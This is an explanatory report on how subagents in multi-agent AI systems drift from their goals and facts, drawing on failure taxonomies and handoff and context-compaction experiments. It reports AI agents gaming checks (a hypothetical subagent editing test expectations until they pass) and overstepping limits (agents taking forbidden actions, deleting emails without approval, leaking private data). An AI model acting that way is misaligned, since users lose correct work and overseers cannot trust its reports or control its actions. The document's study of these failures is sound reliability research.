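# Goal and belief drift among subagents in multi-agent orchestration systems

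## What are orchestrators and subagents, and how can their goals and beliefs come apart?

In a multi-agent orchestration system, one AI agent (the orchestrator) splits a job into parts, hands them to other agents (the subagents) and combines their results. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way, as can research tools that run several web searches at once. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can use up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

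Each of these agents works from its own partial record of the job. Goal and belief drift occurs when an agent's goals or beliefs don't match what the user wants, the actual situation, or what the other agents are assuming. Drift can be gradual, but a subagent can also start with the wrong goal because its instructions were wrong.

### Agents and their contexts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, such as commands that read a file, search the web or change a database. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes its assessment of the situation and calls a tool. The program adds the tool's result to the text the model sees on its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or cannot go on.

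A model's only information about its current task is its context, which is everything it can see at a given step, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Here, an agent's beliefs are whatever it treats as true when it acts, as shown by its context and actions. The term does not imply anything about inner states.

An agent's context mostly grows by addition. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that work on the same data, describes the context as append-only, meaning each step adds to the history without changing earlier entries. If an agent reads a price of 19.99 and someone then changes the price, the context still shows 19.99, and the agent will use that figure until it reads the price again or learns of the change.

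Contexts are also finite. When one fills up, the program often replaces the older part with a summary. Zhu and colleagues point out that a summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on, with no sign that anything is missing. So even an agent working alone can lose track of its goal or the facts, and delegation adds more places where this can happen.

### Why subagents get contexts of their own

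Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives three reasons not to let every subagent see everything. The most basic is that irrelevant material makes a model's answers worse. For example, a customer-support agent may have to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history may run to more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the diagnosis needs only 50 to 100 of them. A separate lookup agent can read the whole history and return a short version. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to delegation in Codex, makes the same argument about test logs and exploration notes, which make the requirements and decisions in the main conversation harder to find.

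Separate contexts also let agents work in parallel, which Anthropic recommends more for thoroughness than for speed. They allow specialisation too, because a subagent can have a handful of tools and instructions written for its one task, whereas an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. People disagree about whether these gains outweigh the losses from separating contexts.

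This separation deliberately keeps a subagent's context short, but it also leaves gaps in what the subagent knows. Claude Code offers an alternative that Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* calls a fork, which is a subagent that starts with a copy of the entire conversation so far. A fork doesn't need the job explained again, but it lacks the clean context that was the reason for having a subagent.

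### One delegation, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that starts by reading the user's question and choosing a strategy. The agent saves this plan outside its context because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens.

The orchestrator then writes each subagent a brief, the text that tells the subagent what to do. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of its system allowed short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

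The orchestrator cannot see how a subagent will interpret its brief, and the subagent does not know what the brief leaves out. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts without the conversation history or the files the main agent has already read. It gets the brief, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's status. The snapshot is taken at the start of the main session, so it may be out of date when the subagent receives it.

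The subagent reads, searches and edits in its own context, and its dead ends and small decisions stay there. The user may tell the orchestrator something new, or another subagent may change a file, but neither update automatically appears in the subagent's context. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them. Claude Code now lets the agent that launched a subagent send it corrections mid-task, but the orchestrator still has to notice that a correction is needed and which subagent needs it.

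An orchestrator's own beliefs can also be wrong. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator in the coding tool Kimi Code that handed 22 commands of a program to 20 subagents at once and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the job had a 40-minute limit. When time ran out, two subagents had reported back, and the program passed 92 of its 440 tests.

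When a subagent finishes, it returns a report, usually a summary. The orchestrator sees the conclusions but not which files the subagent never opened or which assumptions it left unstated. The subagent normally stops there and gets no information about how the orchestrator uses its report.

In the last step, the orchestrator combines the subagents' work. If two pieces rest on conflicting assumptions that neither report mentions, nothing in the orchestrator's context reveals the conflict. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case in which one subagent called another's module with an argument the module did not accept. This caused 34 tests to fail until a third subagent repaired the module.

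### Other ways to arrange the agents

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five arrangements and recommends starting with orchestrator and subagent for most uses. The five arrangements differ in where the goal and the facts are kept.

| Pattern | Where the goal is | Where the facts are |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier: one agent produces a draft, another checks it and sends back feedback | With the generator; the verifier has its checking criteria | In the two contexts, with drafts and feedback passing between them |
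| Orchestrator and subagent | With the orchestrator; each subagent has a brief | Mostly in the subagents' contexts; summaries reach the orchestrator |
| Agent teams: long-lived workers claim tasks from a shared queue | With the coordinator; each worker has its current task | In each worker's context, which builds up over many tasks |
| Message bus: agents publish events, and a router delivers them to subscribers | Spread over the routing rules and each agent's instructions | In the events, and in the contexts of the agents that received them |
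| Shared state: agents read and write a common store, with no coordinator | In the question that opens the store and in each agent's instructions | In the store, and in whatever copies the agents have read |

Each arrangement has its own weakness. A verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" approves whatever it gets. An orchestrator is a bottleneck because if a security subagent finds a flaw that matters to the subagent studying the architecture, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. Team workers can unknowingly make incompatible changes. A router that drops an event fails silently. Agents that share a data store may pursue contradictory approaches or reply to each other's notes indefinitely. Shared state comes closest to giving every agent the same facts, but each agent still acts on the copy it last read.

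### Four ways of coming apart

This invented example includes all four. A shop stores its prices in dollars (19.99), and the owner wants to store them in whole cents (1999) to avoid rounding errors. The owner asks an orchestrator to convert the code and adds that past invoices must not change. The orchestrator starts three subagents, one for the database and pricing code, one for the checkout and its invoices, and one for the public interface that partner websites use to fetch prices. Midway through the work, the owner writes again to say that the public interface must keep using dollars because the partners' software expects them.

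A *distorted goal* reaches the subagent already altered or with a requirement missing. For example, the brief for the checkout might read "convert every price, including invoices" and omit the exception. The subagent would then follow its brief and rewrite last year's invoices. A requirement can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer flagged a missing security approval as a reason to stop, but the approval became a formality for later in the handoff (any passage of work from one agent to another). The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

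A *stale goal or belief* was right when the agent received it but is now out of date because of a change the agent has not taken in. If the orchestrator receives the owner's second message but does not pass it on, the interface subagent has a stale goal and keeps converting to cents. The checkout subagent has a stale belief if it reads 19.99 in the database and writes code that multiplies by 100, but the database subagent then stores 1999 instead. The checkout now charges 199,900 cents, or $1,999, for a $19.99 item. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) reports a milder case from a controlled test. An agent maintaining a shop's code read that free shipping began at 100. The threshold then dropped to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent wrongly answered that an order of 60 did not qualify.

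A goal is *displaced* when an agent receives it correctly but in practice replaces it with a subgoal, a role objective or another agent's example. The database subagent, for instance, has a correct brief and runs the shop's tests to check its work. Some fail because its new discount code rounds wrongly, and it edits the tests' expected values until they all pass. Passing the tests was a means to a correct conversion, but the subagent now treats it as the goal. Or the interface subagent does receive the owner's message and acknowledges it, but then copies its two neighbours and converts everything to cents. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) use "goal drift" for an agent's departure from its original objective, and warn of agents that mistake an instrumental goal for the real one.

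Two agents have *incompatible goals or assumptions* when each follows its brief but their work conflicts. Suppose the owner's message reaches everyone. The database subagent makes the pricing code divide by 100 whenever the public interface asks for a price, and the interface subagent adds the same division to its own files. Each change passes its own tests, but together they turn 1999 into 0.1999, and the partners advertise the item at 20 cents. Neither subagent relied on an old reading or disobeyed its brief; each assumed that the other would not add the division. Programmers call this a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge without a textual conflict but do not work together. Li and colleagues found a real case in which one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755".

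### Why one measure or one remedy will not do

The same omission can cause either a stale goal or a distorted one. If the orchestrator doesn't pass on the owner's second message, the subagent already working on the interface has a stale goal. A replacement that starts an hour later, from a brief that still omits the message, has a distorted goal. The distinction matters because each kind is a mismatch between different things, so an investigator has to look in different places.

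Comparing the original request with the handoff reveals distortion that the final result can hide. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the receiving agent an extra prompt to check authorisation, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the handoffs were the same as before, and in 95.3% of them the requirement had still lost its force.

Staleness is a mismatch between an agent's context and the world. In Liu and colleagues' definition, an agent reads some resource *R* at step *i* and observes *o*. At a later step *j*, *o* is stale if it is still in the agent's context and differs from what a fresh reading of *R* would return. A failure occurs only if the agent then treats *o* as current, so the number of stale entries can differ considerably from the number of wrong answers.

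To measure displacement, researchers compare the goal in the agent's context with its conduct over time. Menon and colleagues had models trade simulated stocks for profit under pressure from messages to favour low emissions. They scored drift at each step as 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*, where *A* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that go against it and *T* is the total budget. The score runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). Some of the apparent drift came from unclear wording. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal fully under a looser prompt, but followed it consistently once the prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held.

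Incompatibility between agents' changes may not show up in any single agent's record, so the changes have to be tested together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, run the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the merged code, and count only the tests that pass with each change alone but fail after the merge. They use the same tests throughout because their initial procedure tested each change only on its own task but tested the merged code on both tasks, so a change that broke the other task's test by itself looked like a clash between the two changes.

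Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A fuller brief would have saved the old invoices, but it would not have helped the interface subagent, whose brief was correct until the owner wrote again. Relaying the owner's new message fixes that problem, provided the subagent acts on it. In some of the trials by Menon and colleagues, models that took over from a weaker agent that had drifted mostly identified the right goal but still failed to follow it fully, so it is doubtful that a simple reminder would cure displacement. A version check, which refuses a write if what the writer read has since changed, could have stopped the $1,999 charge if it covered the price that the checkout subagent had read. It would not have stopped the double division, since both subagents could have been working from current files. To prevent that, someone has to decide beforehand which piece of code does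 the division, or run the finished shop and check a price.

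## How often do failure taxonomies find subagents working to the wrong goal or the wrong facts?

Much of the research on how multi-agent systems fail starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. About a fifth of the failures in its data concern an agent's goal, and about a seventh concern what an agent knew or failed to find out. These are shares of the failures that occurred, and MAST does not measure the chance that a given subagent will drift.

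### What MAST counted

The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, October 2025) covers 1,642 traces, which are full records of a system's run on a task. The traces come from seven frameworks working on benchmark tasks such as writing small programs and solving maths problems. Two of the frameworks, HyperAgent and AppWorld, come closest to an orchestrator with subagents. HyperAgent has a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies, with an agent for each role. The other three frameworks are AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

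Six annotators developed the failure types from traces rather than from a list of expected failures. They read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, noted what went wrong and gradually sorted their notes into types. Three of them then separately applied the draft list to the same five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means perfect agreement. After they rewrote, merged and split the definitions, kappa was 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces. The paper reports the average, 0.88.

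OpenAI's o1, a language model, did the rest of the labelling, using the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels agreed with the human ones with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the humans had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. This check used at most ten traces and pooled all the failure types, so it gives little evidence of how well o1 recognises a rare one.

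The final list has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues (modes 1.1 to 1.5) make up 44.2% of the labelled failures, inter-agent misalignment (2.1 to 2.6) 32.3%, and task verification (3.1 to 3.3) 23.5%.

| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Goal |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | Goal |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | Neither |
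| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Belief |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Neither |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | Belief |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Belief |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | Goal |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0.8% | Belief |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | Belief |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | Neither |
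| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | Neither |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Neither |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Neither |

The three goal modes add up to about 20.7% and the five belief modes to about 14.5%. Cemri and colleagues do not group the modes this way, and the right-hand column involves some judgement. An agent whose actions contradict its own reasoning (2.6) may have displaced its goal, and counting that mode would raise the goal total to 33.9%. An agent that repeats a step may believe the step is not done. But "disobey task specification" includes cases where an agent understood the task and did it badly. The modes also apply to any agent, so they do not distinguish an orchestrator's lapse from a subagent's.

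### Why a share of failures is not a rate

The 14 shares are fractions of all the labels and add up to 100%, so a failure's share can change even if that failure is as common as before. If a developer eliminated step repetition and everything else stayed the same, the goal modes would rise from 20.7% to 24.6% of failures, even though agents were no more likely to lose their goals.

The project's released labels for its first ten ChatDev runs show the same problem on a small scale. Excluding modes 3.2 and 3.3, those runs have 15 failure labels, with nine in a single run and none in five of the runs. Goal modes make up 33% of the labels but appear in 40% of the runs, while belief modes make up 27% of the labels and appear in 20% of the runs. Ten runs are far too few for an estimate, but they show that the share of labels can be higher or lower than the share of runs affected.

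The overall failure rate also varies widely between systems. In the first version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues reported that AG2 failed 15.2% of its tasks, which were maths problems, while AppWorld failed 86.7% of its tasks. Even if goal failures made up the same share of all failures in both systems, an AppWorld user would run into them much more often.

### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

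Cemri and colleagues also tested whether better design would help. ChatDev originally completed 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Clearer role specifications for its agents raised this to 34.4%, and a different way of orchestrating them raised it to 40.6%. The reported gains of +9.4% and +15.6% are in percentage points and amount to three and five extra tasks.

With so few tasks, luck could explain much of the improvement. If a redesign were as likely to break a task as to fix it, five changed results would all go the same way about one time in sixteen. The better redesign still left 19 of the 32 tasks unsolved, and the group concluded that multi-agent systems need deeper structural changes.

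### What MAST cannot show about drift

MAST has no mode for stale shared state. If an agent keeps using a price after another agent has changed it, the modes for lost history, withheld information and ignored messages don't apply. An annotator might mark a later symptom, such as an incorrect verification, or nothing. MAST also has no mode for incompatible goals or assumptions. Stale goals could hardly have come up, because these benchmarks set the task once, at the start, and no user adds a requirement midway.

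Some other catalogues do include staleness. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of failure taxonomies, cites studies of vector databases, which many agents use as memory. Those studies list stale reads and write conflicts among the failures specific to agents, which shows that these failures happen but not how often.

The results also depend on how the frameworks share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that work for different people and keep their records private. It argues that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. If that is right, 5.0 of the 14.5 percentage points for beliefs come from failure modes that an isolated subagent would never show. The claim seems too strong for loss of history, since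 even a lone agent can lose an early instruction when its history is summarized. But it is a good reason not to apply MAST's percentages directly to subagents with separate contexts.

The shares also changed between versions of the paper. The first, from March 2025, used 151 traces from five frameworks and put the three categories at 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%. An April 2025 version put them at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and other figures in the final version differ from its headline shares. Some of this variation is expected when researchers add new systems and tasks, and it means the shares describe a particular collection of traces rather than multi-agent systems in general.

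Most of the traces also come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to remove these failures, because even organisations of capable people fail when their structure is flawed. They may well be right, but their data cannot confirm or refute this.

### How later work quotes MAST

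Several later publications attribute figures to MAST that it does not contain, and some of these mistakes bear directly on drift. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), which proposes a shared store for agents, says Cemri and colleagues found that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, based on 200 production traces. LangGraph is not among the five frameworks in the first version of MAST or the seven in the final one. The taxonomy has no category for consistency errors, and its traces come from benchmark tasks, not production. The range may derive from the share of failures in task verification, which was 31.4% in the first version and 23.5% in the final one, but that category covers checking finished work.

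*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses MAST to classify the failures of agents that forecast probabilities together. It describes mode 2.4 as state desynchronisation, in which agents interpret the same target differently, but both the first and final versions of MAST define mode 2.4 as information withholding. Mode 2.4 has a share of only 0.8%, so anyone who relied on the paper's description would conclude that state desynchronisation is very rare, when MAST never counted it.

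VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) makes a similar leap, reporting that the Berkeley study traced roughly a third of failures to misaligned goals. Outshift, a part of Cisco, sponsored the article and announces tools for aligning agents in it. The figure fits the study's inter-agent misalignment category (32.3%), but only one mode in that category, task derailment (7.4%), is plainly about goals. The category's largest mode is the mismatch between reasoning and action. The broadest count of goal modes given earlier also comes to about a third, but it uses a different set of modes and requires treating every reasoning-action mismatch as a change of goal.

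The failure rates in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) should not count as a replication of MAST. The paper applies MAST to its own fault-investigating agents and gives the prevalence of each failure mode "across our trajectories", but the percentages match MAST's to the decimal. Two unrelated sets of runs would not produce identical figures, so these are almost certainly MAST's own numbers.

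Other errors are smaller. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) wrongly lists CrewAI among the seven frameworks, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still reported the April 2025 shares in June 2026.

### A larger study of failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by comparing failed runs with successful ones. They studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, and the agents ran on open-weight models ranging from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those ran for more than one round.

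A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling here too, but the human check was much larger than MAST's. Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and first described the problems in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. The automatic labels had a micro-F1 score of 0.84 (1 is perfect) against the labels the annotators agreed on.

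Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, but a debate that ends on a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, Pitre and colleagues' term for agents keeping a mistaken reading of the problem from round to round, occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

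So a shared false belief is common in groups that fail and fairly rare in groups that succeed. If multi-round debates fail about half the time, as the attempts overall did, persistent wrong framing would occur in roughly a third of multi-round debates. That is closer to a usable rate than anything in MAST, but it applies to small and mid-sized models in debates. Unlike debaters, subagents usually don't see the whole question or every other agent's answer, and the orchestrator may be the only other agent that looks at their work.

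The study also compared setups that differed in only one respect. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect, which is a reason for some caution about the gain from role specifications in ChatDev. Teams built from a single model had more trouble recovering from mistakes than mixed teams did, perhaps because their members share blind spots. A coding tool that launches many copies of one model might have the same weakness, though the study did not test one.

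Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, so researchers who look only at failed runs will miss most of the errors that a group caught or that did not matter.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

To count how often subagents drift, an investigator has to find which agent went wrong and when, a task researchers call failure attribution. The first benchmark for it, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs, but its logs contain only what the agents wrote, not the instructions and messages they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in at least 21% of those cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such logs.

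Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, adds the missing inputs. It contains 220 failed runs out of 380, from two multi-agent systems (Captain-Agent and Magentic-One) and one single-agent coding system (SWE-Agent). Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Before they met to settle the doubtful cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

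Chen and colleagues then tested automated methods. The best method that used only the trace was an agent that could search it as needed. When given the correct answer to the task, the agent named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the answer, those figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Rerunning the system from a suspect step, to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure, raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

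Hiding the agents' inputs cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%. This matters particularly for distorted goals, because a subagent's brief is one of its inputs. An investigator who sees only the output cannot tell whether the subagent disobeyed a good brief or followed a bad one.

The definition of the decisive step also limits what these benchmarks can show about drift. Chen and colleagues place this step at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact that a later verifier is supposed to catch, the run is recoverable until the verifier misses it, so the verifier gets the blame. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but it undercounts false beliefs because it leaves out the agent that first went wrong whenever another agent should have caught the mistake.

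Newer methods may do better. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, a model trained on runs in which researchers had planted faults or replayed steps with changes. It also notes that most methods work from the trace without a map of which agents communicate with which. Such a map would help with drift because it shows which agents could have received an update.

### What a usable rate would need

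Each kind of drift needs a different denominator to calculate its rate. A study would naturally count distorted goals per handoff, and stale goals and beliefs per change that happens while an agent is working, since they become stale only when something changes. Displacement can happen at any step, so it should be counted per step or per hour of work. Incompatible assumptions arise between agents, so they should be counted per pair of agents, and 20 subagents make 190 pairs.

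Two reports on the same system can appear to disagree if one gives the error rate per handoff and the other gives it per job. Suppose that 2% of handoffs distort the goal and that the errors are independent. A job with one handoff has a 2% chance of containing a distorted goal, while a job with 20 has a 33% chance.

A study would also need a record of the correct goal at every moment. Because the user may change the opening request, the record would have to include every message from the user and its arrival time, every brief, and the state of any shared files when an agent read them. An annotator could then compare the goal and facts an agent was using with those it should have been using at that point. Much of this is easy to collect. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the models to record every request, every response and the tool calls that followed, without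 modifying the agents. The sample should include successful runs, for the reason shown by the debate study.

Finally, the models have to be recent and the comparison with older ones fair. Someone could rerun MAST's tasks with current models and see which failure modes become less common. The same annotator would need to label both sets of traces, because a stricter annotator would find more failures even if the agents had not changed.

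## What gets lost when a task is handed to a subagent?

A handoff can repeat the words of a requirement without presenting it as a requirement. In the missing-approval case from Sun and colleagues, described earlier, a document needed security approval before it could be sent, but the handoff described that approval as a formality for later.

That handoff keeps the fact about approval but loses the rule that nothing may be sent without it, so a search for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem. Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, meaning that the information is still present, from operational preservation, meaning that it still limits what the next agent may do.

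### How often a requirement loses its force

Sun and colleagues describe each blocker (an unmet condition that forbids some action) with four fields. In the example, the stop status is "do not send", the prerequisite is security approval, the responsible authority is whoever can grant that approval, and the fallback is to ask for it.

Each trial had three stages, run as separate model calls. A reviewer with the full policy identified the blocker, a second call wrote the handoff, and a receiving agent chose from a short list of actions. The receiving agent saw the handoff and the goal but not the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 trials and six model configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The reviewer found the blocker in every trial, so a missed blocker cannot explain the later failures.

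Some handoffs kept the blocker intact. The others shortened it, made it part of a plan or changed it in some other way, while the underlying permissions stayed the same. The researchers counted a requirement as deactivated if the handoff omitted it, postponed it, reduced it to a caveat or left out details needed to act on it.

| What the handoff did with the blocker | Requirement deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
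|---|---|---|
| Passed it on intact | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: summarised it over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing: surrounded it with assurances | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: treated it as a change to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
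| Schema-preserving compression: shortened it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions as multihop compression, even though compression damaged handoffs the most, deactivating nearly every requirement. One likely reason is that a deferred approval can look like permission to proceed, whereas a compressed handoff mostly lacks information. In one of the paper's examples, a memory note comes to look like authorisation, and nobody in particular is responsible for checking it.

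The last row is the most useful for system designers. Shortening a handoff did much less harm when the record kept its structure.

### A safe action can hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two receiving agents, for 128 runs per test. Without repairs, the agents recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

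Of the four fields, the stop status mattered most. Restoring everything except the stop status left recognition at 40.6% and forbidden actions at 7.0%. When any other single field was left out, recognition stayed above 90% and there were no forbidden actions. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the prerequisite, so that the agent was told approval was missing but not told to stop, cut them only to 73.4%.

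The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback. This replacement cannot fully explain the absence of forbidden actions, because the version without the fallback kept the old recommendation and also produced none.

The authorisation prompt described earlier worked on these same 64 handoffs without repairing them, and a stricter version prevented every forbidden action. A tester who looked only at the final action would conclude that the system worked, but another agent that later read the same handoff without such a prompt would still receive the faulty instructions.

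Privacy leaks show a similar gap between the final result and the steps that lead to it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a safety constraint loses force as it passes through memory, delegation, messages and tools. For example, permission to inspect a system might turn into permission to edit its production settings. The paper analyses 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and reports private information in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. Filtering the final outputs cut their rate to 2.9% but left the rate for messages unchanged. The paper mainly argues for a way of enforcing constraints. Its figures measure leaks, and it gives no rate for how often delegation itself distorts a constraint.

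### What the experiment leaves open

Sun and colleagues designed their handoff conditions to put requirements under pressure. The 76.7% for ownership deferral therefore measures how often a requirement gives way when the handoff defers responsibility, not how often orchestrators write such handoffs. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a few possible actions. A single model response simulated the several stages of multihop compression, so no real chain of agents was involved.

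The receiving agent's instructions matter even more. The agent had to treat the handoff as authoritative, use a fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and proceed if it contained only a caveat. Once a blocker had become a caveat, proceeding was close to what the instructions required. The forbidden-action rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent with different instructions would behave, as the effect of the authorisation prompt confirms.

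The deactivation rates are more reliable because they describe the handoff before any agent acts on it. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without being told which condition each came from. They found deactivation in 90% of those from the damaging conditions or with partial repairs, and in under 2% of those meant to preserve the blocker. Averaged over all conditions, the rates still varied widely by model, from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4-Pro without extended reasoning. The requirement lost its force in 22.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's trials, but the model never chose a forbidden action.

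### Prohibitions are easy to lose

Context compaction, where an agent summarises its full context and in effect hands the job to itself, provides evidence from less artificial settings. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

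Salle and colleagues tested agents on a task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary of the conversation typically lost one rule, and by the tenth about two of the three were gone. They note that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. A subagent briefed with a summary probably has the same problem, though the study did not test subagents.

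*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average in a hard test. The researchers had inserted these constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, some of which were stitched together from unrelated conversations. Summaries kept more of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, but no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them.

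Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the constraint. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user's next message restated the constraint, so the missing text explains much of the problem but not all of it.

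An agent can also start to break a prohibition that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that by the thirteenth turn of a long debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response but broke a rule against bullet points in 63% of them. Three of the four models with detailed results followed requirements better than prohibitions as the conversation grew. A monitor that checks only for required content would miss these violations.

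Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate program that extracts constraints from the conversation and attaches them to the summary. This kept over 90% of the inserted constraints. Like the structured handoff that did well in Sun and colleagues' work, this method doesn't rely on a requirement being preserved when the surrounding text is rewritten.

### Why a summary of a summary is worse

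When work passes through several agents, each may base its handoff on the previous agent's. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested real chains of this kind with six models, including GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to pass on knowledge they had worked out themselves, so the experiment is more relevant to beliefs than to goals.

Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In a check with one model, an agent that knew nothing won 0.6% of the time, and one with a correct note of at most 300 characters won 95.8% of the time. A short note could therefore hold what an agent needed to win. In the main test, eight agents played one round each, with only a 300-character note passed from each agent to the next. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and kept its full history.

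Every model did worse as a chain of eight agents than as a single agent. The chain's gains from experience were 19% to 48% smaller, and it finished at about the level the single agent had reached after two and a half to four rounds.

Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. Giving each new agent the full record of earlier rounds removed the loss, within the margin of error, so changing agents did not itself cause it. When Liu kept the 300-character limit but let the writer of each note consult the full record, GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of the loss and GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70%. Those figures come from the ten games in which each model lost most, so they probably overstate the benefit. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 61%. Most of the loss still came from writing each note from the previous one.

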